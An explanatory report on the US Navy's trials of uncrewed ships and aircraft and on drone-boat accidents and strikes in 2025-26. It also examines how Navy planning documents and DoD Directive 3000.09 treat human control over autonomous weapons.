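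Eleven touchdowns without a reported accident are a small sample from which to judge safety. On that evidence alone, the true accident rate could be as high as 24 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The engineers also had evidence from simulations and tests ashore. The carrier trials proved that the landing was possible, but they could not establish how often it would go wrong in bad weather or over years of service.

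In 2013 the Navy planned to retire its two X-47Bs and use a crewed Learjet running their software for refuelling trials, but it kept them flying. In April 2015 an X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight, taking fuel from a tanker off the coast of Maryland. Its software held it in position close behind the tanker, which requires great precision but no judgement about an enemy. The Navy had designed the X-47B as a demonstrator for a future strike aircraft, but never used it to test the decisions that a strike would involve.

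### Sea Hunter and the rules of the road

Sea Hunter is a ship about 130 feet long with a narrow main hull and an outrigger on each side. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, christened it in Portland, Oregon, in April 2016. Its original purpose was to detect and follow very quiet diesel submarines (C4ISRNET, 2016), which is dull work for a crew when it goes on for weeks.

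The Sea Hunter prototype cost $23 million and had a planned range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, according to Pellerin (2016). Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, expected later ships to cost $15,000 to $20,000 a day to run, compared with $700,000 for a destroyer. These forecasts were made before the sea trials, and the two ships would do very different jobs. Work also imagined putting missiles aboard, but the prototype had none.

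An autonomous ship has to obey the international collision regulations. When two motor vessels are crossing, for example, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the other should normally hold its course. The software must first recognise the situation, since different rules apply to overtaking and to meeting head-on. It must also identify the kind of vessel, because a motor vessel normally gives way to one that is fishing or under sail. The other captain may also break the rules, in which case holding course could cause a collision.

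DARPA tested the software on a substitute vessel before Sea Hunter was ready. Pellerin reported that these trials had shown the software could follow the regulations, with sensors and software acting as automated lookouts. People remained responsible for the mission and supervised the ship remotely. Some of Sea Hunter's software came from CARACaS, and JPL's engineers had been working on the same regulations for smaller boats. The announcement does not give the number of encounters or mistakes, so it cannot be used to compare the system with a human crew.

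In January 2019 Leidos, the company that developed Sea Hunter for DARPA, announced that the ship had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back with no crew aboard. Technicians from an escort vessel did board it briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems. Each leg was about 2,200 nautical miles, or nearly eight days at 12 knots. The voyage was a serious test of the machinery, which had to run for days without an engineer to repair a pump or clear a filter.

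The crossing was a weaker test of collision avoidance, because a ship in mid-Pacific may meet hardly any other vessels for days. An hour in a busy harbour could present more difficult encounters than the whole trip. Because Sea Hunter had an escort, the crossing also does not show what would have happened if the ship had broken down alone.

Sea Hunter and a similar ship, Seahawk, took part in a fleet exercise off California in April 2021. USNI News reported that the exercise included a live missile shot. A crewed destroyer, the John Finn, fired the missile. In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of another uncrewed ship, Ranger, launching a large SM-6 missile from a container on its deck. The video shows that Ranger can carry and fire the missile, but not how people chose and approved the target.

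### Dahlgren's plan for an armed Textron boat

Canning's old laboratory at Dahlgren had meanwhile returned to arming robots. In December 2017 it signed a research agreement with Textron Systems to fit weapons to the company's Common Unmanned Surface Vehicle, the boat that crossed the Potomac by itself at the Dahlgren demonstration in 2018. The boat had a payload bay about 20 feet long and could carry 3,500 pounds on deck. The engineers wanted to fit a gun and Longbow Hellfire missiles, mainly to fight small, fast attack craft and to support troops ashore.

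The engineers planned a gunfire demonstration later in 2018 and a live missile shot in 2019. NSWC Dahlgren Division made clear that the Navy had no funded programme to buy the result. The 2018 announcement therefore shows only what they wanted to build.

They wanted much more than a remotely controlled gun. Kevin Green, a technical lead at Dahlgren, described weapons with "automation of the entire kill chain" (all the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and minimal dependence on a usually unreliable data link. He argued that the weapons had to be as automated as the boat, both to reduce the number of operators and to work beyond the horizon. Canning had made both arguments more than ten years earlier.

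The division of work between sailors and software was less clear. Sailors and marines would fire the missiles through a battle management system, which suggests that a person would order each launch. They would use "the autonomous system" for detection, tracking and "direct fire engagement" with the gun. That could mean that a sailor chooses a target and software keeps the gun pointed at it, or that the software also decides when to fire. The announcement does not mention Canning's rule about machines and people, which would be very hard to apply to an attack craft with a crew aboard.

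Green's plan is also hard to reconcile with Klunder's promise in 2014 of a human always in the loop. If the link is usually unreliable, a boat that waits for approval of each shot will often be unable to fire. A sailor could approve a particular target while the link still works and let the boat finish the attack, which would satisfy a loose reading of the promise. The boat would then have to keep track of the right vessel, and nobody could call off the attack if the target's crew surrendered.

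### Collisions and software faults in 2025

By 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats in larger numbers under Replicator, a Pentagon programme to deliver thousands of cheap uncrewed craft by August of that year. One was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a boat about 16 feet long built by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software to make it autonomous.

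In June 2025 support vessels began towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post quoting Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the boats started with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, and the crews were supposed to enable it only when they were far out at sea. Reuters reported in August 2025, apparently about the same trial, that a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him.

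Reuters also described a collision during a test off California in July. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea built one of the boats, and Saronic, a Texas company, built the other. A person familiar with the incidents blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

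Both accidents were dangerous, though neither involved a weapon. The towing accident seems to have been caused by a fault in switching modes, a danger covered in the Pentagon's 2007 safety guide. The collision suggests that systems for avoiding other vessels could still fail in 2025, nine years after DARPA reported success with Sea Hunter's software. The boats and their software were different, which is a reason not to assume that a successful trial of one design shows that the next will work.

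Some of the Navy's testing now aims to find out how the boats can be used. A team at the Carderock division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center tries out tactics with uncrewed boats and aircraft, including swarming and operating without satellite navigation. In *NSWC Carderock Team Advances Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Tyer (2026) quotes the team's leader, William Gottwald, as saying "we're figuring out how to use it". This is a reasonable way to learn, but systems engineers recommend starting with the concept of operations.

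### Live attacks in 2025 and 2026

In late September 2025 the small warship Cooperstown launched four uncrewed aircraft and one uncrewed boat in an exercise to sink a retired frigate, the Simpson, in the Atlantic. The drones made three strikes on the frigate. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) reports that staff ashore commanded most of the exercise, with a robotics coordinator monitoring each machine. The Cooperstown had no robotics specialist aboard, and the Navy later thought one might have helped. Commanders also suspended most drone flights for a few days because they suspected radio interference.

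One of the aircraft also photographed more than 20 naval vessels sailing close together, which gave the Navy pictures for training software to recognise ships. The strikes did not require such recognition, because people had selected an empty hulk as the target and the organisers would have kept other ships away from it.

American forces first used drone boats in combat on 12 July 2026. Three Saronic Corsairs, 24-foot one-way attack boats that can carry up to 1,000 pounds and are destroyed on impact, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, according to a US Central Command statement quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). The statement does not describe the operators' role. Because the facility is fixed, planners could choose it as the target before launch and leave only the steering to software. People may still have been inside, and a boat that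 loses its link on the way cannot alert its operators to a change in the situation.

Five days later, the Navy used a GARC in the same way against the retired assault ship Peleliu off Hawaii. The Navy confirmed that this was the craft's first live-fire exercise (Defense News, 2026). Published accounts of the attack differ. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) describes two "Navy-piloted" boats that both exploded against the hull. TWZ's *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) quotes a source who said that only one of the two attacked, using Anduril's full autonomy package.

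TWZ is probably right about the number of boats, because the second one filmed the damage afterwards. The disagreement over steering is harder to settle, since a sailor can still watch the camera and correct the course of a boat with a full autonomy package, and "piloted" may be a loose word for that. The accounts agree that the target was a ship the Navy had already chosen to sink. The exercise therefore tested whether a GARC could reach a known target and explode, but not how it would perform against a moving warship among merchant vessels.

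The operator's role is clearest in a missile test during the same series of exercises. A Saildrone Surveyor, an uncrewed boat designed for long surveillance missions, fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles after receiving data on a target standing in for a fast attack craft. It fired them through the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System, which the company's announcement describes as remotely operated, so a person at a distance controlled the weapon, even if the boat performed other tasks autonomously. The announcement, published in Seapower Magazine as *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026), calls the test an advance in "autonomous naval warfare". The company did not report whether either missile hit, or how long the operator had to examine the target before firing.

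*US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized drone vessel left in October 2026 on the first deployment for its type. Other ships are cleared from the area before a sinking exercise, but not before a deployment.

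## What planning documents said about human control of weapons

The tests at sea mostly did not settle who would decide to fire a robot boat's weapons. Navy planners and their advisers had been writing about that question since at least 2004. A master plan sets out what the Navy wants to build and in what order, and senior officials sign it. An advisory report has less authority because the Navy can ignore it. Neither binds a commander as policy does, but their wording is good evidence of what the writers expected machines to do with weapons and how long they expected people to keep making the decision to fire.

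### Clearing mines without an operator

The planners went furthest towards full automation where the target was a sea mine. The Department of the Navy's *The Navy Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) Master Plan* (2004) divides mine clearance into four steps: detecting an object, classifying it as mine-like, identifying it as a mine, and neutralising it. In the two-pass option, a search vehicle identifies the mines and another comes back to destroy them, which gives an operator the chance to look at each image first. In the single-pass option, the vehicle that identifies a mine also leaves a small charge beside it, which a timer or an acoustic signal later sets off. The planners called this "fully automated" version the ultimate goal.

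Their main reason was time. In the worst case they considered, the Navy would have to clear 900 square nautical miles in seven days. They assumed that the classification sensor would produce eight false contacts per square nautical mile, or 7,200 in all. If an operator needed a hypothetical two minutes to examine each one, the work would take 240 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

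The same figures are a much weaker reason to omit the operator's final check before a mine is blown up. The planners assumed that the identification sensor would cut false contacts to two per square nautical mile, or 1,800 in total, which an operator could check in 60 hours. Communication was the greater obstacle, because the planners thought a vehicle that kept surfacing to consult someone would waste too much of the mission.

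A mistake in mine clearance usually means blowing up a rock or a wreck, so plans for "fully automated" clearance are weak evidence of how much automation the planners would accept in attacks on people. For a vehicle trailing a crewed submarine, they listed attack, non-lethal weapons and information gathering as options, and made the choice depend on the rules of engagement.

### Three firing modes for a robot boat

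A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered all the Navy's unmanned vehicles in *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005). It wrote that even highly autonomous systems need people to set the rules of engagement and to "authorize the use of weapons". The committee expected people and software to keep sharing decisions in most vehicles "for the foreseeable future", though undersea vehicles might be an exception because communicating with them is so difficult.

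Yet the committee also listed "autonomous target acquisition and engagement" among the capabilities the Navy's long-term vision required. It recommended basic research on software that would choose whether to avoid a threat, use countermeasures, evade it or attack it. These statements are compatible if a person authorises a kind of attack in advance, as a captain does with Aegis, and the software then picks the target. So "authorize" does not necessarily mean that a person would approve each shot.

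By 2007 the Navy had the master plan for robot boats that the 2003 advisory panel had found missing. In the Department of the Navy's *The Navy Unmanned Surface Vehicle (USV) Master Plan* (2007), the planners described three ways for a boat to attack a submarine:

- **Manual:** the boat reports what it has found, and a person evaluates the report and gives a specific order to fire.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the boat works out its best firing options, and a person has a veto or "positive control", but receives little information from the boat to check them against.
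- **Autonomous:** the boat decides what it has found and whether to fire, much as a mine does.

The plan's semi-autonomous mode combines positive control, which normally keeps a person in the loop, with a veto, which only puts the person on the loop. Elsewhere, the plan uses "semi-autonomous" for a boat that needs "human verification and permission to fire". A reader can't tell from the term alone whether a system could fire if the operator did not respond.

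The missing information may matter more than the type of approval. An operator who sees a recommended torpedo shot but little of the evidence behind it can approve it only on trust, as the Patriot operators had learned to do. The planners presumably accepted this to reduce radio traffic. They wrote that developers of robot boats must "wean" themselves off bandwidth by making the boats more autonomous.

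For weapons in general, the planners wrote that human-in-the-loop control would be required "for the near term" and for "most weapon applications", which left room for exceptions. They wanted to make sure that the boat had properly identified its target, and they said the software for interpreting camera and infrared images was in its infancy. Because they based the requirement on what machines could not yet do, better software would weaken it.

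### Why submarines came first

The planners saw attacks on submarines as a likely early use of autonomous firing, partly because there is little time to fire. If a boat loses contact with a submarine that can travel at 6 knots, after 10 minutes the submarine could be anywhere within one nautical mile of its last known position, an area of about 3 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes, the area is about 28 square nautical miles. A small torpedo can search only a limited area, so a boat that waits half an hour for permission to fire may have little chance of hitting the submarine.

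Their other reason was that civilians seldom travel in submarines, so the danger to non-combatants might be low enough to permit autonomous release "under certain conditions". The Navy could announce a "kill box", as it announces minefields, so that innocent vessels would stay out.

Civilians can keep clear of a kill box more easily at sea than in a town. Announcing the box protects neutral submarines less well, because their captains may not hear the warning or may ignore it, and they will not reveal their positions. Sinking one could bring another country into the war. The planners recognised a similar danger to friendly forces and wanted stronger safeguards as firing became more autonomous.

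The planners called their general approach "crawl-walk-run". In the crawl stage, a boat stays in constant contact with people who make its decisions. In the walk stage, it steers itself but needs human permission for major decisions, such as pursuing a target or releasing a weapon. In the run stage, it communicates only when its mission requires it and is otherwise "completely independent". The planners gave no year for moving from one stage to the next. They wrote that more autonomous use of weapons "may be considered" as confidence in the system and its targeting software grew.

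They credited the laboratory at Dahlgren with significant work on the legal problems, but they also expected legal opinions and precedents to develop as the Navy fielded each weapon and used it in operations. That reasonably describes how rules of engagement mature, but it is a poor substitute for deciding beforehand. It also leaves a new weapon's intended use partly undefined, though Navy lawyers assess that use when they review the weapon.

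### The advisory committee in 2012 and 2017

A panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee returned to the subject after interviewing more than 80 experts in about four months. It worried that other countries' missiles, submarines and mines could keep American ships out of large areas of ocean. The Navy could not expect more ships, and an enemy would probably disrupt its communications, so the panel wanted machines that could work with little communication.

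*How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012), a report by a Naval Research Advisory Committee panel, stated that the degree of human involvement would vary, "but with humans remaining in the loop". The panel also reported that there was "no universal view" on how much armed systems should be allowed to do by themselves, so its statement about the loop expressed its own expectation rather than a settled Navy position.

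The panel expected that many decisions would remain too complex for software "for the foreseeable future" and advised designers to leave those to people. This advice was narrower than a limit on lethal force. It rested on the software's shortcomings, and the panel did not argue here that people should keep some decisions however good machines become.

The panel's example of mine clearance shows how little human involvement "in the loop" might require. The Knifefish, an undersea vehicle, searched the seabed and brought its sonar recordings back to a ship, where people made the final identification. In the panel's improved version, the vehicle would identify mines itself and work with a second, armed vehicle that would destroy them. The panel marked communication as "optional!" on the slide for this version.

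The panel paid more attention to law and ethics than earlier planners had. It wanted developers to consider these questions early, and noted that the Navy had run into legal trouble over low-frequency sonar after failing to fully investigate its environmental effects. It also thought future machines would learn instead of following fixed rules, so testers would have to examine them "like we test humans".

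That comparison is limited because an examiner who passes a young officer can assume a good deal of ordinary judgement that the exam did not cover, but nobody can assume the same of software, however well it does in the exam. The examiner can assume, for example, that the officer knows a man waving a shirt from a burning boat is probably not attacking.

In 2017 the Naval Research Advisory Committee was much more impatient, warning that adversaries could soon defeat the United States in several areas of warfare unless the Navy adopted autonomy faster. It expected that systems would "eventually" make decisions and develop new actions on their own, with people "out-of-the-loop". It gave no date for this, and the closest example it cited was a self-driving taxi in Singapore.

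The committee also used the terms differently from people who write about weapons. It described a car's emergency braking as a system with the driver in the loop, even though the car brakes without the driver's approval, including when the driver is asleep. A gun that worked this way would fire without approval, and people who write about weapons would say its operator was on the loop when awake and out of the loop when asleep. The phrase "human in the loop" in a report on autonomy in general is therefore weak evidence that a person approves the system's actions.

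Two of the committee's examples come closer to combat. In one, software trained on labelled pictures of children, refugees and "men with guns" watches for threats from a Marine vehicle. The committee reported that a Google system had described the contents of photographs with 94 per cent accuracy. That was impressive in 2017, but at the same rate the software would make 60 mistakes in 1,000 pictures. The committee proposed it to relieve tired Marines of constant watching, where a false alarm does much less harm than firing by mistake.

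In the other, missiles approach an F-35 fighter. Because software is faster than the pilot, it jams the missiles, releases chaff and briefly flies the aircraft. It then returns control to the pilot, who attacks the assigned target. But the committee did not make this division of work a rule. Its ten recommendations cover data, testing, purchasing, recruitment and leadership, and none concerns who may release a weapon.

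### Putting autonomy on a scale

Planners often summarised a machine's independence with a number. The best-known scale goes back to work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan in the 1970s and has ten levels. Here they describe the gun on a patrol boat that has found a possible attacker:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a sailor does everything |
| 2 | Lists the possible responses |
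| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the sailor approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the sailor vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the sailor |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the sailor only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the sailor only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the sailor |

For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because at level 6 and above the gun can fire without anyone's approval. The numbering makes this step look no bigger than the one from level 2 to level 3.

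The National Research Council compared two other scales. The team developing the X-45, an experimental combat aircraft, used four levels: manual operation, management by consent, management by exception, and full autonomy. The Army used ten for its ground vehicles, but these mostly describe how well a vehicle perceives its surroundings and crosses difficult terrain, and none covers firing. A vehicle at level 9 on the Army's scale could therefore be unarmed, need approval to fire, or fire without it.

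The committee concluded that no single number could describe a system's autonomy. It proposed measuring both mission complexity, which is the number of different things the people and the machine can do together, and degree of autonomy, which is how much the machine does without people. By these measures a thermostat is completely autonomous but has a very simple job, while a crewed fighter has a complex job and little autonomy. The difficulty of the surroundings also matters, since a boat's job is easier in an empty sea than in a crowded harbour, so a fuller grade would cover mission, environment and independence from people.

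### Grading one patrol boat

The Department of the Navy's 2007 plan describes a boat that would guard a port or a coast, perhaps for weeks, and move by itself to intercept threats. It could warn another vessel by loudspeaker, mark it with paint balls, or attack it with a gun, missile or torpedo. The planners allowed for people, software or a mixture of the two to interpret the sensor data and make the decisions.

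Suppose the Navy sets up the boat in two ways. In version A, the boat steers itself, but a sailor checks what it has found and must approve every shot. In version B, a sailor steers by remote control all day, while software identifies attackers and fires. The grades below are illustrative:

| Function | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 8 | 1 |
| Detecting vessels | 8 | 8 |
| Identifying attackers | 4 | 8 |
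| Firing | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Both versions average 6.25, although a sailor controls the gun in one and software controls it in the other. Averaging is also questionable because the steps may not be equally large. The highest grade does not distinguish the versions either, since it is 8 for both.

Grading the boat in three parts does not solve the problem, because the score for independence depends on how it is measured. Mission and environment might score 7 and 8 out of 10 in both versions, since the boat does the same job in the same harbour. The National Research Council described independence both as the share of mission capabilities the machine handles and as the share of time without operator intervention. By function, version A is 50 per cent independent (steering and detecting) and version B is 75 per cent. By time, version A is more than 99 per cent independent if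 its sailor is busy for 10 minutes a day, while version B is at zero because somebody is always steering.

The time-based measure therefore makes the boat with the autonomous gun appear to be under closer human control. The committee then multiplied mission complexity by degree of autonomy to produce a value from 1 to 10, although it had just explained why one number was not enough. Version A would score near 7 and version B at the bottom of the scale. This value may help an engineer compare development costs, but anyone who wants to know who controls the weapon needs the separate grade for firing.

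### Why the Defense Science Board wanted to drop the levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The task force thought that programmes had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a computer share work at a given moment. Developers had instead used them to rate a whole vehicle, which would start at one level and then advance to a harder one.

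The task force objected that a machine on a real mission performs many functions at once, and people may share in each to a different degree. How much they share also changes during a mission. The patrol boat in version A is at level 8 for steering and level 5 for firing at the same time, and a commander might move firing back to level 1 when a fishing fleet arrives.

The task force also believed that the levels led to worse machines. Developers trying to reach the next level concentrate on what the computer can do, and may neglect the displays that tell operators whether it is still doing what they want. When something unexpected happens, the forces have to use extra people to compensate. Such brittle designs had also created new ways to fail, some of which led to deaths by friendly fire.

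In place of the levels, the board proposed that designers examine a system from three directions:

- **Who is involved:** what the software does for the vehicle's operator, for the leader of a team of vehicles and for the mission commander
- **When:** how the division of work changes between launch, patrol, an unexpected encounter and return
- **At what cost:** what the design gives up, for example when software that is very precise in expected situations copes badly with surprises

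For the patrol boat, the first view would separate the sailor who watches the camera from the commander who decides which vessels count as threats. Under the second, somebody would have to decide in advance what happens if a ferry enters the area during an attack. The third might show that a recogniser tuned to fast attack boats performs poorly during a regatta. The board warned that designers who make such trade-offs without noticing can cause avoidable collateral damage, as well as failures that investigators later blame on "human error".

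Using the three views is a better way to design a boat than giving it a number, because the designer has to state whether a person or software decides to shoot. But somebody else has to supply the rule for who should decide, since a designer could go through all three views, assign the decision to software, and still have followed the method correctly.

The board also wanted to calm fears of machines acting without limits. It wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that people supervise every system to some degree. That is true if supervision includes deciding where to lay a CAPTOR mine, but a definition that broad offers little reassurance, because people who worry about autonomous weapons mostly want to know whether somebody will look at a target before the weapon attacks it.

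### A plan to remove people, or routine forecasting

The table compares the documents, with wording that limits a statement in time in bold.

| Source | Standing | Who selects the target | Who approves fire | More autonomy later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of the Navy, 2004 | Plan | Software identifies mines | An operator can check a mine's image first in the two-pass option | Yes; "fully automated" mine clearance is the goal |
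| National Research Council, 2005 | Advice | People and software together in most vehicles, **"for the foreseeable future"** | People authorise the use of weapons | Yes, including autonomous engagement |
| Department of the Navy, 2007 | Plan | A person or the boat, depending on the mode | A person, for "most" weapons and **"for the near term"** | Yes, as confidence grows |
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Advice | Depends on each system's design | Depends on each system's design | Yes, where it helps people and machines do the mission |
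| Naval Research Advisory Committee, 2012 | Advice | People, where the decision is too complex for software **"for the foreseeable future"** | People stay "in the loop", but there is no agreed view on armed systems | Yes |
| Naval Research Advisory Committee, 2017 | Advice | Software could help to spot armed men | No recommendation | Yes; people **"eventually"** "out-of-the-loop" |

A suspicious reader could see these documents as a steady plan to remove people from decisions about killing. Every document forecasts more autonomy, and the phrases that protect human control tend to come with a time limit. The "crawl-walk-run" sequence ends with a completely independent boat. On this reading, requiring human approval was a way to get armed robots accepted, after which the Navy could gradually drop the requirement.

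The weak point of this reading is that the Navy does not seem to have been following a steady plan. In 2012 its advisers found that programmes were developing separately, with "divergent expectations" of what autonomy should do. In 2017 they complained that the Navy was still far too slow. The "run" stage also covers all uses of robot boats, including searching for mines and collecting intelligence. The planners treated autonomous firing as something the Navy might consider. Many of the reasons for autonomy, such as needing less bandwidth and fewer operators, would also apply to unarmed boats.

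Routine forecasting is the more convincing reading of the documents. People who write a master plan are supposed to list what might become possible, and a committee that studies autonomy is likely to recommend more of it. But the wording does not support the claim, which defenders of this reading sometimes make, that the forecasts stopped at a firm limit on lethal force. The 2007 plan comes closest to a rule, but it covers only "most" weapons and only the "near term", which has surely passed. Its stated reason has also weakened, because software now recognises ships and vehicles far better than it did then. A planner who took the text literally could argue today that the condition for relaxing human control has been met for some targets.

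Recognising a vessel is only part of identifying an attacker, and it would be a mistake for a planner to treat them as the same. The human role could shrink gradually, even without a secret plan, as each improvement in recognition removed one more reason to ask a sailor.

The Defense Science Board found that troops had used many unmanned systems in ways the developers had not anticipated. The Pentagon had rushed the systems into recent wars with little time to refine their concepts of operations, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. A phrase about human control in a master plan would have done little to restrain commanders in those conditions. A lasting limit would need an order that commanders and programme managers had to follow. The Pentagon first issued such an order for autonomous weapons in November 2012.

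## The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and its later changes

On 21 November 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Unlike the Navy's forecasts, it was binding on the whole department. It does not bind other agencies, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it therefore doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

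Drafting the directive took 18 months. Paul Scharre, the specialist who commented on the James River boats, led the working group and later annotated the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Canning was the group's only member from a service laboratory. He has claimed that the directive "closely mirrors" Dahlgren's approach, but its definitions and exemptions only partly support this claim.

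### What makes a weapon autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by what a person still has to do after activating them. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, so both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" weapons count as autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, track them, determine when to fire and steer a missile to them. A sailor who selects a speedboat on a screen and lets the software fire 30 seconds later is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon.

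The word "intended" matters because a missile that locks on to a target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the target they selected. The old anti-ship Tomahawk might have qualified when its crew had one enemy ship in mind, even though the missile searched a wide area of sea and picked the ship it hit.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the Navy could test the X-47B and Sea Hunter without regard to it. It also excludes mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The mine exclusion would presumably have covered CAPTOR, which selected its target submarine without human supervision.

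### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, a phrase that appears in neither the 2012 version nor its successor. A weapon that fires without anyone approving the shot can comply, because a commander may exercise that judgment earlier by deciding where and when to activate the weapon and what it may attack.

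People on both sides of the debate have wrongly described the directive as requiring a human in the loop. Stop Killer Robots' critical *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) credited it with recognising a "basic requirement" for a human in the loop when the decision is to use lethal force. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

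Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, has rejected this reading. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) wrote that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement that does not exist. The official's statement could be true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, which is not what most people understand by the phrase.

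### Who has to approve the weapon

Under the 2012 version, three officials had to approve an autonomous weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to do so before formal development and again before fielding. The directive excused three classes of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
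- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming a radar

A weapon in one of these classes still had to pass the ordinary purchasing process, the tests and the legal review. The three officials could approve a weapon outside these classes, including one that selected people as targets, if they were satisfied that it met the standard. The Stop Killer Robots review therefore overstated the restriction when it said that, for up to ten years, only non-lethal autonomous systems were permissible without a high-level waiver. A lethal system could be approved through the senior review and needed a waiver only to skip it.

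Before development, the officials had to check that the design allowed for human judgment and that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended or, if it could not, stop or request an operator's input. They also needed to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they had to check the test results, the training and the displays, and lawyers had to complete their review. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

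These checks come fairly late. The directive's current version defines fielding as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Formal development begins only after the early technology work and a preliminary design review. A laboratory can therefore build an experimental robot and fire its gun on a range before any of the senior officials has considered it.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the Office of Naval Research, reported that nine years after the directive was issued, nobody had yet proposed a weapon that needed the review. The services may have been cautious, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exempt classes. The finding does show that the directive worked mainly through its exemptions in those years.

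### The tests it demands

The services must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The tests must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts of a system interact with a complicated environment. If all the boats had chased the first intruder and left their ship unguarded, as they might have, that would have been a harmless example.

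Testing continues after a weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change has not damaged any safety feature. They must also look for new operating states (such as patrolling, following a vessel or waiting for a lost link to return) and test how the system behaves in each. If the way the system moves between states changes, the whole system may have to repeat operational tests. A boat with 10 states has up to 90 possible transitions (10 × 9), and adding an eleventh state raises the number to 110. The Fire Scout's fault occurred in one such transition, the switch to its lost-link routine.

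The directive gives no acceptable rate of mistaken attacks and no minimum number of trials, and leaves the Pentagon's research and testing officials to develop standards. The current version says the duty to minimise failures should not be read as a demand for the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything. This is reasonable, but without set limits, two programmes could both pass "rigorous" testing with very different error rates.

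### The changes of January 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. In ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon official described it as "a clarification, not a major change". The new version has 24 pages, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense. Advocates and experts told the publication that a new flow chart and a working group had turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the aim was to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

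The central standard stayed the same, but several smaller changes matter for armed boats:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of crewed ships and bases | The weapon is aboard the ship or vehicle, or guards a fixed base | The weapon may also be elsewhere, linked by a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not excused | Excused if an operator supervises and the target is equipment |
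| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| People and things nearby | Covered only through the general rules | Reviewers must check that the design and concept of employment account for risks to "non-targets" |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

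The lost-link change is probably less serious than it looks. A boat that picks a new target after losing contact is acting as an autonomous weapon, and if its builders intended that, it would still need senior approval unless another exemption applied. But the old sentence specified what designers had to prevent, and a tester could check it by switching off the radio. The change to the waiver clause also has less effect than it may appear to, because another paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon.

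The 2023 text closed a possible loophole by defining the "specific target group" that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select. The group must be a particular set of targets, such as one flotilla of enemy vessels, rather than a type of target, however carefully described. A sailor who authorises attacks on "small, fast boats" is therefore operating an autonomous weapon.

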